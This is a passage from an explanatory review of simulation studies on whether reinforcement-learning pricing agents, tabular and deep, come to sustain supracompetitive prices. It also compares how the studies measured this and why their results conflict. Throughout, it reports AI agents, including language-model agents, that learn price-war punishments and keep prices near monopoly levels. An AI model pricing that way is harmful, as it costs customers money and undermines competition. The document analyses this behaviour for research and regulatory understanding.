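Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters for tabular Q-learning. They took 12 pairs of trained agents, switched off learning, and let the policies play for 100 periods, either with their original partners or with agents from other runs. The original pairs earned high profits. Most of the new pairs earned less than they would have if both agents had charged the competitive price. A policy paired with an unfamiliar agent faces combinations of prices that were rare in its training, and it can respond to them poorly. In earlier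 experiments by other researchers, rematched agents kept learning, and high prices returned after roughly 40,000 periods.

A seller that deploys a trained agent doesn't know its rivals' algorithms, costs or training, and it pays for every mistake the agent makes while adapting. Luo and colleagues consider 15 minutes a realistic interval between price changes, based on Amazon's repricing tool. At that rate, 40,000 periods take about 14 months.

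### Records of a rival that no longer exists

A deep agent with a replay buffer adapts more slowly still, because it keeps training on old records. Suppose the buffer holds 50,000 records, as Murthy and Pandey's did, and the rival changed its policy 5,000 periods ago. Then 45,000 of the records, or 90%, describe the old policy, and so do about 115 records in a random training batch of 128.

Those records are accurate, but they are a bad guide to what will happen next. Suppose the old rival stayed at 1.925 after the agent cut its price, so the agent earned 0.41 in a second period at 1.66. The new rival responds with 1.473, and the agent earns 0.20 in that second period. If old and new records of this situation appear in the same proportions as in the whole buffer, a critic that fits their average will predict 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.39, almost twice what the agent will actually earn.

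The last old record leaves the buffer 45,000 periods later, or about 15 months if the agent sets a price every 15 minutes. This example assumes the rival changed only once. A rival that learns continuously fills the buffer with records of many slightly different policies, and the agent trains on all of them as if they came from a single policy.

A buffer of 5,000 records would solve the problem of stale records in this example, but it would also hold less variety. Proximal policy optimisation largely avoids the problem because it hardly reuses old data. Any simulated market that combines a replay buffer with a learning rival has stale records. Their effect on the final price is harder to establish, since the rival's learning also affects the price in other ways.

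### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

*Catastrophic forgetting* means that a network does badly on old examples after training on new ones. Frick's simulated agents, for example, stopped punishing price cuts. A pricing agent might similarly learn to handle a price war, spend a year in a calm market, and then respond badly to the next price war.

*Loss of plasticity* is a different problem, in which the network gradually loses its ability to learn. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes the tension between taking in new data and keeping what a system already knows. An agent that changes quickly will tend to forget, and one that protects its old knowledge may be slow to respond to a new rival.

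Psychologists first reported loss of plasticity in neural networks around 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed it systematically for modern deep learning. The researchers gave image-recognition networks a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

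The same researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, using proximal policy optimisation. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction of the floor. The robot walked well until the first change, then did worse with each new surface. In another test they kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt. Most units in its network had become *dormant*, or almost never active, and the weights had kept growing.

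The floor never changed in the test with constant friction, but a reinforcement learner's data still change whenever its policy does, because they depend on its own behaviour. Every simulated market with two learning agents also contains a second loop. If an agent stops charging 1.90, it collects no new data on that price, and its rival collects none on how to respond to it. Both agents then have less evidence about high prices, so they become less likely to try them.

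Dohare and colleagues preserved plasticity by resetting a tiny share of little-used units at every step, or by adding a penalty that keeps the weights small. Later work suggests other causes and remedies:

- *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) connects the problem to growing weights. When weights are large, an update of the same size changes the network relatively little. Raising the effective learning rate again can bring back much of the lost ability.
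- Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, found that the loss disappeared in several tasks when they added a replay buffer and processed its contents with a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models. For a pricing agent this remedy has a cost, because the old records may describe an old rival.
- Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each image or text task into the next instead of switching abruptly. Networks stayed able to learn for much longer. A small change in the task leaves the network close to a good solution, while a sudden change can leave it stuck at a poor one.

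All of these experiments used images, text, simulated robots or other standard tasks, so they don't show that pricing agents lose plasticity. Liu and Mou's result suggests that it depends partly on whether the rival changes its prices gradually, in small steps, or abruptly, by starting a price war. The number of steps the agent learns from also matters. The robot's performance began to fall after about 3 million steps, and a seller that changes its price every 15 minutes would need 85 years to make that many decisions. Frick's simulated runs lasted 50,000 periods. But an agent that trains in a simulator first could reach millions of steps much sooner.

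### Choosing how to adapt

A seller can decide how its agent should adapt. Luo and colleagues let each seller choose a trained policy to start with and a learning rate for adjusting it in the live market. Each seller's best choice depends on what its rival chooses, so choosing is itself a game, which they call a *meta-game*.

One example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects in each round. One player starts with tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The other starts with win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its move after a good result and switches after a bad one. An opponent that always defects can exploit win-stay, lose-shift, earning a long-run value of about 59 and leaving it with about 12. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, which gives tit-for-tat about 60. In the equilibrium of this small meta-game, the first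 player does best by keeping tit-for-tat fixed, while the second gains by learning until it always cooperates.

For the pricing version, Luo and colleagues ran 500 training games in the standard test market, which gave them 1,000 tabular policies. They sorted these by how much each earned with its training partner and how much it earned against an opponent that plays the best response to it. They used three types:

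- *Less colluding* policies earn little with their partners, but an opponent can't exploit them easily.
- *Colluding* policies earn a lot with their partners and little against a best response.
- *Robust colluding* policies earn a lot in both cases.

A seller could either combine any type with a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, or start from random values with a rate of 0.5. The researchers simulated each pairing 4,000 times, with different policies and starting prices, and never matched a policy with its own training partner. They then looked for equilibria of the meta-game. In some of these, sellers choose at random between several options.

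The table shows what sellers choose in each setting. The last column gives the average profit gain over the whole game. These gains are approximate because they are calculated from the published profits, which are rounded to two decimals.

| Setting | What sellers choose in equilibrium | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, 10,000 periods | Both choose colluding, rate 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same setting, second equilibrium | Colluding at rate 0.5 (49%), robust colluding at various rates (51%) | 0.4 |
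| Equal costs, 3,000 periods | Robust colluding at 0.005 (83%), less colluding at 0.5 (17%) | 0.2 |
| Unequal costs, 10,000 periods | High-cost seller: mostly robust colluding at 0.005. Low-cost seller: mostly less colluding at 0.005 | 0.3 |
| Equal costs, 10,000 periods, choice of optimistic or more pessimistic starting values | Robust colluding at 0.5 (63%) or 0.05 (37%), both with the more pessimistic values | 0.2 |

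When sellers have equal costs and about three months to adapt, high prices can result from choices that are rational for each seller. Luo and colleagues report profit gains of about 0.7 and 0.5 for the two equilibria. These are higher than the averages in the table, presumably because the agents earn less before they have adapted to each other. Agents that trained together can exceed 0.8 with almost no adaptation, so experiments that keep training partners together overstate the profit gains that agents trained separately would achieve.

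The exact equilibrium depends on the options available. When the researchers offered five learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, sellers in equilibrium chose robust policies and no longer chose colluding ones, with a profit gain of about 0.4. Prices were still high, but there was no longer an equilibrium with a gain of 0.7.

Shorter horizons reduce collusion because sellers have less time to recover from early losses. A colluding policy with a fast learning rate can learn to cooperate with an unfamiliar rival, but the rival may exploit it while it learns. Over 3,000 periods, or about one month, sellers mostly prefer a policy that is safe from the start and changes little.

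**Unequal costs** give the lower-cost seller less reason to cooperate. When one seller's unit cost is 1 and the other's is 0.8, the low-cost seller prices competitively and barely adapts, and the high-cost seller protects itself. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists, but their profit figures support a weaker claim. The two sellers earn about 0.19 and 0.36 per period, still somewhat more than the 0.17 and 0.31 they would earn at competitive prices, though some of the difference may come from the early periods. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of about 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but they gave both sellers the same algorithm and settings, and a low-cost seller that can choose its own algorithm has better options.

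Cutting both sellers' costs to 0.8 also reduced collusion, although the monopoly profit was higher. Lower costs make undercutting more profitable, so sellers moved towards policies that are harder to exploit.

**Pessimistic initial values** make agents less likely to search for cooperation. Luo and colleagues rescaled each policy's table without changing which price it preferred in each state. With optimistic values, an agent's profit estimates start near the monopoly level, about 6.7 in the standard market. Actual profits fall short, so the agent lowers its estimate for the price it just charged and soon tries another. With pessimistic values, the estimates start closer to the competitive level, about 4.5, so an ordinary profit gives the agent little reason to change its price. Sellers therefore want a policy that works well from the beginning. Two agents with identical preferred prices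 can behave very differently once they start learning, because their tables can hold different values that don't show in their initial prices.

How well an algorithm does also depends on what its rivals use. Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with *upper confidence bound* learning, which adds a bonus to the average profit of rarely tried prices, then charges the price with the highest total. These agents colluded more than the Q-learning agents. A Q-learning agent that started from random values was a weak choice against other Q-learning agents, but it did well against the upper confidence bound agents and became part of the equilibrium.

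The language-model agents, which used GPT-5-mini, played only 50 periods with four possible prices. Two versions, whose prompts included records of earlier play against robust opponents, sustained nearly monopoly profits in equilibrium. One of them could also restore high prices after a long spell of competition. Without these records in its prompt, the model usually charged the competitive price.

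All of this evidence comes from simulations, and none of the agents used deep reinforcement learning. The sellers also know each other's costs when they choose. A deep agent adapting to its rivals would also have to cope with stale records and spillover between prices, so the same learning rates may not work for it.

### When slow learning pays

In Luo and colleagues' simulations, a low learning rate mainly protects a policy that already works well. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) finds that learning slowly can also help because a fast learner can make its rival cut prices sooner. The paper is purely theoretical and uses no neural networks or market data.

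Two firms each choose between a high and a low price. Each firm's algorithm charges the high price with some probability, and keeps adjusting that probability in whichever direction raises current profit. The algorithms don't react to what the rival did last period, so they can't punish it. The low price is always more profitable for a firm, whatever its rival charges, so both algorithms are certain to end up there. Each firm chooses only its algorithm's learning rate, and wants to maximise discounted profit along the way.

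In the paper's example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low one. If they differ, the firm with the low price earns 9 and the other earns −3. Switching to the low price therefore gains a firm 1 when its rival's price is high (9 instead of 8), and 2 when its rival's price is low (−1 instead of −3). While firm 1's probability x of charging the high price is above zero, it falls at the speed

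(γ₁ / 2) × (2 − y)

where γ₁ is firm 1's learning rate and y is firm 2's probability of charging the high price. The same formula, with the roles reversed, applies to firm 2. As firm 1 moves to the low price, x falls, (2 − x) rises, and firm 2 moves faster as well. Firm 1 gains by undercutting a rival whose price is still high, but by learning quickly it shortens the time in which it can do so.

In the model, both firms start with a 90% probability of charging the high price, and the discount rate is 1. If firm 2's learning rate is 1, firm 1 does best with a rate of about 0.908, even when it can choose any rate. If both firms choose freely, each settles on a rate of about 0.479. Prices then take about 2.5 units of time to become fully competitive, compared with 1.2 if both rates were 1. Each firm's discounted average profit is about 4.3, compared with 2.5 if both rates were 1 and −1 if prices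 were competitive from the start.

Learning slowly doesn't always benefit a firm. If undercutting a high-price rival gains at least as much as matching a low-price one, a firm that learns faster also slows its rival's learning, so each firm wants to learn as fast as possible. If matching gains more, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with slow learning exists for some starting points, provided that a firm with the low price loses enough when its rival cuts too. More patient firms choose lower learning rates, in direct proportion to the discount rate.

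The standard test market, reduced to the prices 1.473 and 1.925, meets only part of this condition. Undercutting a rival at 1.925 gains 0.03, and matching a rival at 1.473 gains 0.105, so a fast learner speeds up its rival. But when the rival cuts its price, the low-price firm loses 0.145, which is 1.4 times the gain from matching, and the proof requires a ratio of about 1.8. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that sellers in the standard market would choose to learn slowly, though it shows that they might in a market with different profits.

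When the condition holds, customers pay high prices for longer, even though the algorithms never punish a price cut and always become competitive in the end. A regulator that checked only the prices they settle on would find nothing wrong.

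## What prices do deep learning agents arrive at?

In simulations, deep agents have settled at almost every level between the competitive and the monopoly price, and a single learning method can end up near either end of that range. In the standard test market, Deng and colleagues measured a profit gain close to 0 for two sellers that both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), while Frick reports gains above 0.8 for the same method in the same market. Results differ partly because researchers built and measured their markets differently, and partly by chance, since two runs of identical software can also end far apart.

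### Quicker agents and larger markets

Hettich put deep Q-networks into the standard test market in 2021, when nearly all earlier work had used tabular agents. With two sellers, his agents consistently learned to keep prices high, and did so much sooner than tabular agents. At 30 price updates an hour, the most that Amazon's interface then allowed, his agents' prices would begin to rise after about four weeks, while the tabular agents of Calvano and colleagues would need more than three years to finish learning.

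Networks also make larger markets feasible to simulate. With ten sellers and 15 prices each, a table would need about 8.6 trillion cells, while Hettich's network would need about 1,900 weights. Collusion weakened as he added sellers and disappeared with seven or more. It seemed to return in large markets when he used his knowledge of how the agents learn to change how their inputs describe the market. The number of sellers at which collusion disappears therefore depends partly on the agent's design.

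Frick also found lower profits with more sellers. His soft actor-critic agents had an average profit gain of about 30% with two sellers and 25% with three. With four, gains were lower still, and it took about 100,000 periods for a sizeable share of price cuts to become unprofitable.

### Deep agents compared with tables

Deng and colleagues tested whether deep agents keep prices as high as tabular agents do. They paired agents that used the same method but learned separately, and let them choose from 15 prices in three markets. The first was the standard logit market. The second was the textbook Bertrand market with identical products and a cost of 0, where the competitive price is 0 and the monopoly price is 0.5. The third added a capacity limit, so that neither seller could serve more than 60% of potential buyers. Deep agents played 100,000 periods and tabular agents 1,000,000, with 20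 seeds for each combination.

A year earlier, the same group ran a similar experiment with 50 seeds and runs twice as long (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024, *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The table gives the average profit gain for the methods used in both studies. The 2025 values are approximate.

| Market | Method | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
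| Logit | Tabular Q-learning | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Logit | Deep Q-network | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Logit | PPO, 15 prices | 0.07 | 0 |
| Identical products | Tabular Q-learning | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Identical products | Deep Q-network | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Identical products | PPO, 15 prices | 0.27 | 0 |
| Capacity limit | Tabular Q-learning | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Capacity limit | Deep Q-network | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| Capacity limit | PPO, 15 prices | 0.48 | 0.34 |

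The deep agents earned less than the tabular ones in every market and in both years. Yet the 2024 preprint reads as a warning about collusion by deep agents, while the 2025 paper presents them as competitive. For the logit market, the two accounts differ mainly because the researchers changed how they reported nearly identical profits.

In 2024, Deng and colleagues counted a run in which the two sellers' prices were close together as collusive if its price gain was above 0.05, which is only 0.023 in price. By this rule, 62% of the deep Q-network runs in the logit market and 60% of the runs with PPO on a price list were collusive.

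The price list can produce much of that result. The preprint follows the definitions of Calvano and colleagues, whose list has no price between about 1.466 and 1.505. If both sellers charge 1.505, neither can earn more in that period by switching alone to another listed price, so 1.505 is a competitive price for them. But its price gain is 0.07, which counts as collusion under the preprint's rule, and its profit gain of 0.12 is slightly more than deep Q-networks averaged in either year. PPO agents that could charge any price within the range had a profit gain of about −0.01, and only 24% of their runs counted as collusive.

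In the 2024 version of the capacity market, a price of 0 is not an equilibrium, although the preprint uses it as the competitive price. Buyers whom the cheaper seller can't serve may go to the more expensive one, so a seller whose rival charges 0 can charge 0.20, sell to a fifth of potential buyers and earn 0.04, almost a third of its share of the monopoly profit. It is therefore unsurprising that no run of any method counted as competitive in that market. In the 2025 version, the more expensive seller gets no buyers, which removes this opportunity.

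Neither point explains why gains also fell in the market with identical products. Between the two studies, the researchers shrank the networks from 256 to 64 units per layer and halved the length of the runs, so the cause is unclear. The later study also left out soft actor-critic, which in 2024 had been the most collusive deep method in the logit market, with an average profit gain of 0.29 and 80% of its runs above the threshold. The 2025 conclusion that deep agents price close to the competitive level therefore covers only deep Q-networks and PPO.

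### When the two sellers differ

In 2025, Deng and colleagues also gave one tabular agent a higher learning rate than the other, testing six pairings of the rates 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The faster learner tended to charge less and earn more, most clearly when the rates were 0.5 and 0.01. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues found that slow learning can be profitable, but they studied a different kind of learner, one that ignores the rival's last price.

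In another test, a deep agent faced a tabular agent that had trained for a million periods and then stopped learning. The tabular agent charged around 1.8 against a deep Q-network and 1.75 against PPO. Both deep agents settled near 1.6, with profit gains mostly above 1, while the tabular agent's profit gain was around 0. The most profitable one-period price against a rival at 1.8 is about 1.61, so the deep agents had only to find the best reply to an opponent that was no longer learning. Deng and colleagues see the result as an advantage of deep learning, but a tabular agent that kept learning might have cut its own price.

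The last comparison paired a deep Q-network with a PPO agent. The researchers were concerned that the deep Q-network's frequent updates would disrupt PPO if both learned in the same market, so they ran two markets in parallel. In each, one agent learned against a copy of the other, and the researchers refreshed the copy every 1,000 periods.

They conclude that mixing methods makes high prices less likely, but their results support this only in part. In the logit market where the PPO agent learned, it charged close to the competitive price and earned nearly the monopoly profit. The deep Q-network's price drifted up towards the monopoly level, and its profit fell to about the competitive level. The two agents' average profit gain was therefore roughly 0.5, far above the 0 to 0.1 of pairs that share a method. In the market where the deep Q-network learned, the two agents charged similar prices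 on average. The agents never learned at the same time in either market, as they would if two firms deployed these programs.

### A hundred runs of soft actor-critic

Frick ran 100 pairs of soft actor-critic agents in the standard logit market for 50,000 periods each. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed. By the end, profit gains ranged from 10% to 60% and averaged about 30%, with roughly one run in ten above 50%. The average is almost the same as the 29% that the 2024 preprint reports for soft actor-critic. The preprint's agents discounted future profits and ran four times as long, so this agreement is some evidence that the result does not depend on one group's software.

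Sellers can reach a profit gain of 30% without clever pricing, though. Frick mentions a benchmark of 40% for uniform pricing. Under the test market's formulas, two sellers who picked every price at random from the range open to his agents (1.43 to 1.97) would have a profit gain of about 50%, because that range excludes nearly all prices below the competitive one. To find out whether his agents had learned a stable way of keeping prices up, Frick tested what happened when one of them cut its price.

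He freezes both policies and has the agents charge their mean prices for 50 periods, so that prices settle. He then makes one agent cut its price for one period to whatever would earn it most against its rival's last price. Both agents then follow their own policies again. He compares the profit of the agent that cut its price over 100 periods, starting with the cut, with what it would have earned without the cut. He does this for both agents in all 100 runs, for a total of 200 tests.

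The price cut did not increase profit in 36% of the tests (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). Frick's abstract gives this figure as 36% of simulations, but his results section counts individual agents. A price is stable only if neither seller gains by cutting it. If 72 of the 200 agents had nothing to gain from a cut, prices were stable in at most 36 of the 100 runs, and possibly far fewer.

Agents can also pass the test at low prices. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41% of the agents passed. At the competitive price, no price cut is profitable, whatever the rival does next. The share fell to 29% after 30,000 periods and then rose to 36%, but the confidence intervals for these two figures overlap. Agents in more profitable runs were slightly more likely to pass (correlation 0.20).

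When a price cut raised profit, the gain was usually very small. Across all tests after 50,000 periods, the median change in profit was a gain of 0.003%, and a quarter of the tests gained 0.017% or more. The rival's reaction may take back most of the gain, but gains can be this small even without a reaction. If both sellers charge 1.55, their profit gain is about 0.27, close to Frick's average. The best cut from there is to 1.51, which raises profit by 0.7% for one period, or 0.007% when averaged over 100 periods. An agent therefore has little incentive to learn to undercut a moderately high price.

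Frick repeated the test with price cuts that lasted five periods. Of the cuts that had been unprofitable when they lasted one period, 83% were still unprofitable when they lasted five. In the runs that pass the test, the rival responds to a cut by lowering its own price, and then both prices rise again. Researchers disagree about whether such patterns are really punishment.

Frick's PPO agents reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did. They would not have cut their prices in response to a seller that undercut them. Frick considers this unsurprising, because methods that learn only from their current policy tend to cope worse with unfamiliar situations. His explanation does not account for why the PPO agents of Deng and colleagues converged to the competitive price instead.

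### Stock limits, deadlines and more than two sellers

Airlines and hotels sell a limited stock that becomes worthless after a certain date. In theory, a deadline should make collusion impossible for rational sellers. In the last period, no one can punish a price cut afterwards, so both sellers charge the competitive price. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, a price cut in the second-to-last period can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first day of sales.

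*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) tests whether deep agents follow this logic. Two sellers compete over a sales season of 20 periods. Each seller starts with 8,800 units and is restocked to that level for the next season. The agents observe the last prices and the remaining stock. Demand is the same as in the standard test market, with 1,000 potential buyers per period. The researchers trained 100 pairs of agents with each method, for 1,000 seasons with PPO and 50,000 with deep Q-networks.

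With both PPO and deep Q-networks, the two sellers first converged to competitive prices and later raised them together. By the end, the collusion index was 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for deep Q-networks. The index combines the two sellers' profit gains, giving more weight to the lower one. If both gains are 0.2, the index is 0.2, but if one is 0.4 and the other is 0, the index is only 0.1.

The deep Q-networks partly learned to account for the deadline. They raised prices during the season and lowered them near its end, when a cut could no longer have consequences, but they did not extend this reasoning back to the start of the season. Longer seasons led to more collusion with both methods.

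Limited stock also raises the competitive price, because a seller that undercuts can't serve all the buyers it attracts. The competitive price is 1.693 in this market, compared with 1.473 in the standard market, while the monopoly price is 1.925 in both. A pair with an index of 0 in this market would therefore charge prices about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices of the standard market.

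The highest profit gains come from a market with three or five sellers. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024), deep Q-networks and PPO agents adjusted their last price up or down in small, medium or large steps. Demand followed one of three rules: all buyers went to the cheapest seller, buyers spread out in proportion to how far each price was below 2, or half the demand followed each of the first two rules. Each run had 10,000 episodes of 365 periods, and the researchers repeated every setting five times.

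Every run ended with prices above the competitive benchmark. Profit gains were consistently above 0.7 and sometimes above 1, and PPO agents earned more than deep Q-networks. Prices kept moving in cycles, in which the sellers started near the benchmark, raised their prices step by step until buyers stopped purchasing, and then lowered them again. In one example where buyers chose the cheapest seller, two sellers charged 2.00 and sold nothing, while the third charged 1.50 and earned the full monopoly profit of 25.

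These gains look larger than they are because the benchmark is too low for two of the three buying rules. Schlechtinger and colleagues set the competitive price at 1.01, just above the cost of 1. That price is correct when all buyers choose the cheapest seller. When buyers spread across sellers, a seller that raises its price alone from 1.01 to 1.50 sees its share of buyers fall only from a third to a fifth, so its profit rises about thirtyfold. Sellers can therefore achieve part of the measured gain without coordinating.

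The upper end of the scale has a similar flaw. In another of their examples, one seller charges 1.01 and two charge 1.75, and together they earn about 25.6, slightly more than a single seller could earn at the monopoly price, so profit gains can exceed 1. The published profits match a market in which the lowest price determines how many buyers come and the higher-priced sellers then get a share of them.

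Two other results differ from those in the standard market. Increasing the number of sellers from three to five did not lower prices, whereas Hettich's and Frick's agents colluded less when there were more sellers. Hiding rivals' prices from the agents also changed little. Schlechtinger and colleagues suggest that an agent can roughly infer its rivals' prices from its own profit.

### The results side by side

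The table covers the deep agents only. Where researchers tested several methods, the results follow the same order as the methods.

| Study | Market | Method | Runs and length | Measure | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, 2024 | Logit, 2 sellers | DQN, PPO with 15 prices, PPO with any price, SAC | 50 runs, 200,000 periods | Profit gain | 0.07, 0.07, −0.01, 0.29 |
| Same runs | Same | Same | Same | Price gain | 0.06, 0.05, 0.00, 0.21 |
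| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | Logit, 2 sellers | DQN, PPO | 20 runs, 100,000 periods | Profit gain | About 0.1, about 0 |
| Frick | Logit, 2 sellers | SAC | 100 runs, 50,000 periods | Profit gain | About 0.30 |
| Frick | Logit, 3 sellers | SAC | 100 runs, 50,000 periods | Profit gain | About 0.25 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Logit with limited stock, 2 sellers | DQN, PPO | 100 runs, 1,000,000 periods for DQN and 20,000 for PPO | Index based on profit gain | 0.23, 0.43 |
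| Schlechtinger and colleagues | Three buying rules, 3 or 5 sellers | DQN, PPO | 5 runs per setting, 3,650,000 periods | Profit gain, from a low benchmark | Above 0.7, in places above 1 |

### Why the studies disagree

Knowing which method an agent uses doesn't help much in predicting its price. PPO prices most competitively of the deep methods in Deng and colleagues' study, but it earns more than deep Q-networks in the other two studies that compare the two methods. Differences between markets can't fully explain this, because Frick's PPO agents faced the same demand as those of Deng and colleagues.

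Tuning is a likely cause of PPO's low prices in the logit market. Every deep agent has a dozen or more settings, and researchers choose them with different goals. For the 2024 preprint, Deng and colleagues fixed one seller at the competitive price and chose the learning rates and discount factors that brought the other seller to that price fastest. This procedure may favour settings that make agents competitive. It gave PPO a learning rate of 0.00005, near the bottom of the range they tried. Friedrich and colleagues found that both PPO and deep Q-networks compete more at low learning rates, because they adapt too little to build up high prices together. Neither study tests whether this explains PPO's low prices.

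Friedrich and colleagues also found more collusion when deep Q-networks had a larger replay buffer and when PPO trained longer on each batch of data. They could prevent collusion by filling PPO's batches with experience from several markets running in parallel, a common way to speed up training. Deng and colleagues attribute the low prices of deep Q-networks to random draws from the buffer, which they argue break the link between one period and the next and make it hard for high prices to become established. By that reasoning, a larger buffer should reduce collusion, which is the opposite of what Friedrich and colleagues found.

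Frick chose his settings by random search. In the main text, he reports that high profits and punishments persist even when a setting changes by more than a factor of ten, but in the appendix he claims robustness only for changes up to a factor of ten. He adds that the settings mainly affect how many runs pass the price-cut test.

Deng and colleagues found that changing what agents remember and observe affects the prices of tabular agents but hardly affects those of deep agents. Tabular agents that see both sellers' past prices charge less when they remember three periods instead of one, though still more than the competitive price. Tabular agents that see only their own last price charge close to the competitive price, and they charge more when they remember more periods.

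**The length of a run** affects the result because prices often fall before they rise. Frick's agents would have looked competitive if their run had stopped after 10,000 periods. But the agents of Deng and colleagues stayed near the competitive price in runs of at least 100,000 periods, so a shorter run than Frick's can't explain their low prices.

Researchers also use different rules for when to measure prices. Deng and colleagues average the last 10,000 periods, whether or not the policies have settled. Frick looks at the last 5,000 periods, then freezes the policies and tests them without their random variation. Schlechtinger and colleagues count a run as settled if average prices stay steady for more than 100 episodes and remain steady until the end. They first average the 365 prices in each episode, so a run can meet this rule even if prices still cycle within every episode.

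### One firm gets one run

Researchers average over many seeds to describe a method, but a firm that deploys an agent gets only one outcome. In Frick's simulations, where the average profit gain is 0.30, two runs that differ only in their seed could produce gains of 0.10 and 0.60. If both sellers charge the same price, the lower gain corresponds to a price of about 1.50 and a profit per period of about 0.234, and the higher gain to a price of about 1.66 and a profit of about 0.292.

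An average can also hide a gap between the two sellers' prices. In the 2024 preprint, 48% of the tabular pairs in the logit market ended with clearly different prices. So did 8% of the soft actor-critic runs, while another 12% ended at the competitive level and 80% above it. Deng and colleagues expect that a firm would correct or replace an agent that was stuck at such a price. But a firm that doesn't know the competitive price may not be able to tell a bad run from a difficult market.

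With few runs, even the average is uncertain. In the preprint, the profit gain of a soft actor-critic seller had a standard deviation of about 0.24 across runs, so an average over 50 runs would typically be off by about 0.03, and an average over five runs by about 0.11. Schlechtinger and colleagues had only five runs for each setting, and Murthy and Pandey's misleading average price gain of 1.03 also came from five.

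## What strategy lies behind the prices?

Suppose two sellers in the standard test market both charge 1.78 for a year. Each earns about 0.323 per period. Either could cut its price to 1.62 and earn 0.355 until the other reacted, yet neither does. At least three kinds of policy would produce this price record:

- Each agent has learned to answer a cut with low prices of its own, so a cut does not pay.
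- Each agent charges 1.78 whatever its rival does, so a rival could undercut it indefinitely. Frick's PPO agents priced in roughly this way.
- Each agent reacts to its rival's prices, but haphazardly. Some other sequence of prices would earn more, and neither agent has found it.

These can overlap, because a seller that never undercuts an unresponsive rival has also missed a more profitable price. An observer can't tell them apart from the price record, which covers only periods in which nobody cut prices, without also knowing what each agent would charge after a cut. In a simulation, researchers can read this from the frozen policies, or force a cut and watch how the agents respond. The experiments that do so mostly use tabular agents.

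### The forced price cut

In the best-known test of this kind, Calvano and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 pairs of tabular agents for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. They stopped a run when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations. In the one combination they examined in detail, the average gain was 85%, but only 28% of the pairs ended with both sellers at the same constant price. Another 37% settled on two different constant prices, and the rest moved in cycles, mostly of two periods.

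The researchers then forced one agent, for a single period, to charge the price that would earn it the most against its rival's last price, after which both agents returned to their learned policies. The rival lowered its price in the next period, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Such a cut reduced the forced agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average. Across all pairs, more than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

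Calvano and colleagues read this pattern as a punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation. They never saw a grim trigger, they explain, because exploration during training would sooner or later have set it off and left both agents stuck at low prices.

They also considered whether prices simply return to a resting point, as a pendulum does after a push. They argue against this because, after a small cut, prices moved further away before they returned. When one agent cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents charged around 1.55 in the next period. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a table can pair any state with any price. Prices therefore don't have to move smoothly as a pendulum does, and a path that jumps away and then comes back needs no special explanation.

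Calvano and colleagues' comparisons with less capable agents are better evidence. Agents without memory, which can't punish a price cut, had a profit gain only slightly above the 12% that the price list alone can produce. Impatient agents also earned less. As the discount factor δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%. It rose a little when δ fell further, which theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower δ also makes the agents replace old information faster, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of patience.

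Finally, they checked whether each agent's policy was the best reply to its partner's. In about half of the pairs, neither agent could do better in the states that arise in normal play. On average, agents earned only 0.2% less profit than the best reply would have earned. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit a trained agent. Later work disputes this.

### Other policies with the same pattern

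Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars, just as cuts do. A human cartel would have little reason to retaliate against a rise, because a seller that raises its price loses customers to its rival. The agents could also settle on a price below the competitive one and punish departures from that lower price. So the price war after a forced cut isn't a response to cheating in particular.

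This doesn't rule out a threat. Under the milder alternative to a grim trigger, both sellers charge 1.473 for one period whenever their prices differ, so they punish a rise exactly as they punish a cut. With 1.78 as the usual price and δ = 0.95, this rule also makes any cut unprofitable. Epivent and Lambin accept that punishing rises as well as cuts can be part of an equilibrium. With only two prices, the rule is the same as win-stay, lose-shift. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studies Q-learning in a market small enough for a person to interpret the policies, and reports that the most successful agents learn exactly this strategy.

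Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) raise a different objection in *Artificial Collusion*, showing that prices can drop and return after a forced cut even when the policies contain no scheme of reward and punishment. They analysed the standard market with two prices, where each agent has only four states and therefore 16 possible policies, so researchers can check all 256 pairs. With 15 prices, each agent has 15^225 possible policies, a number with 265 digits.

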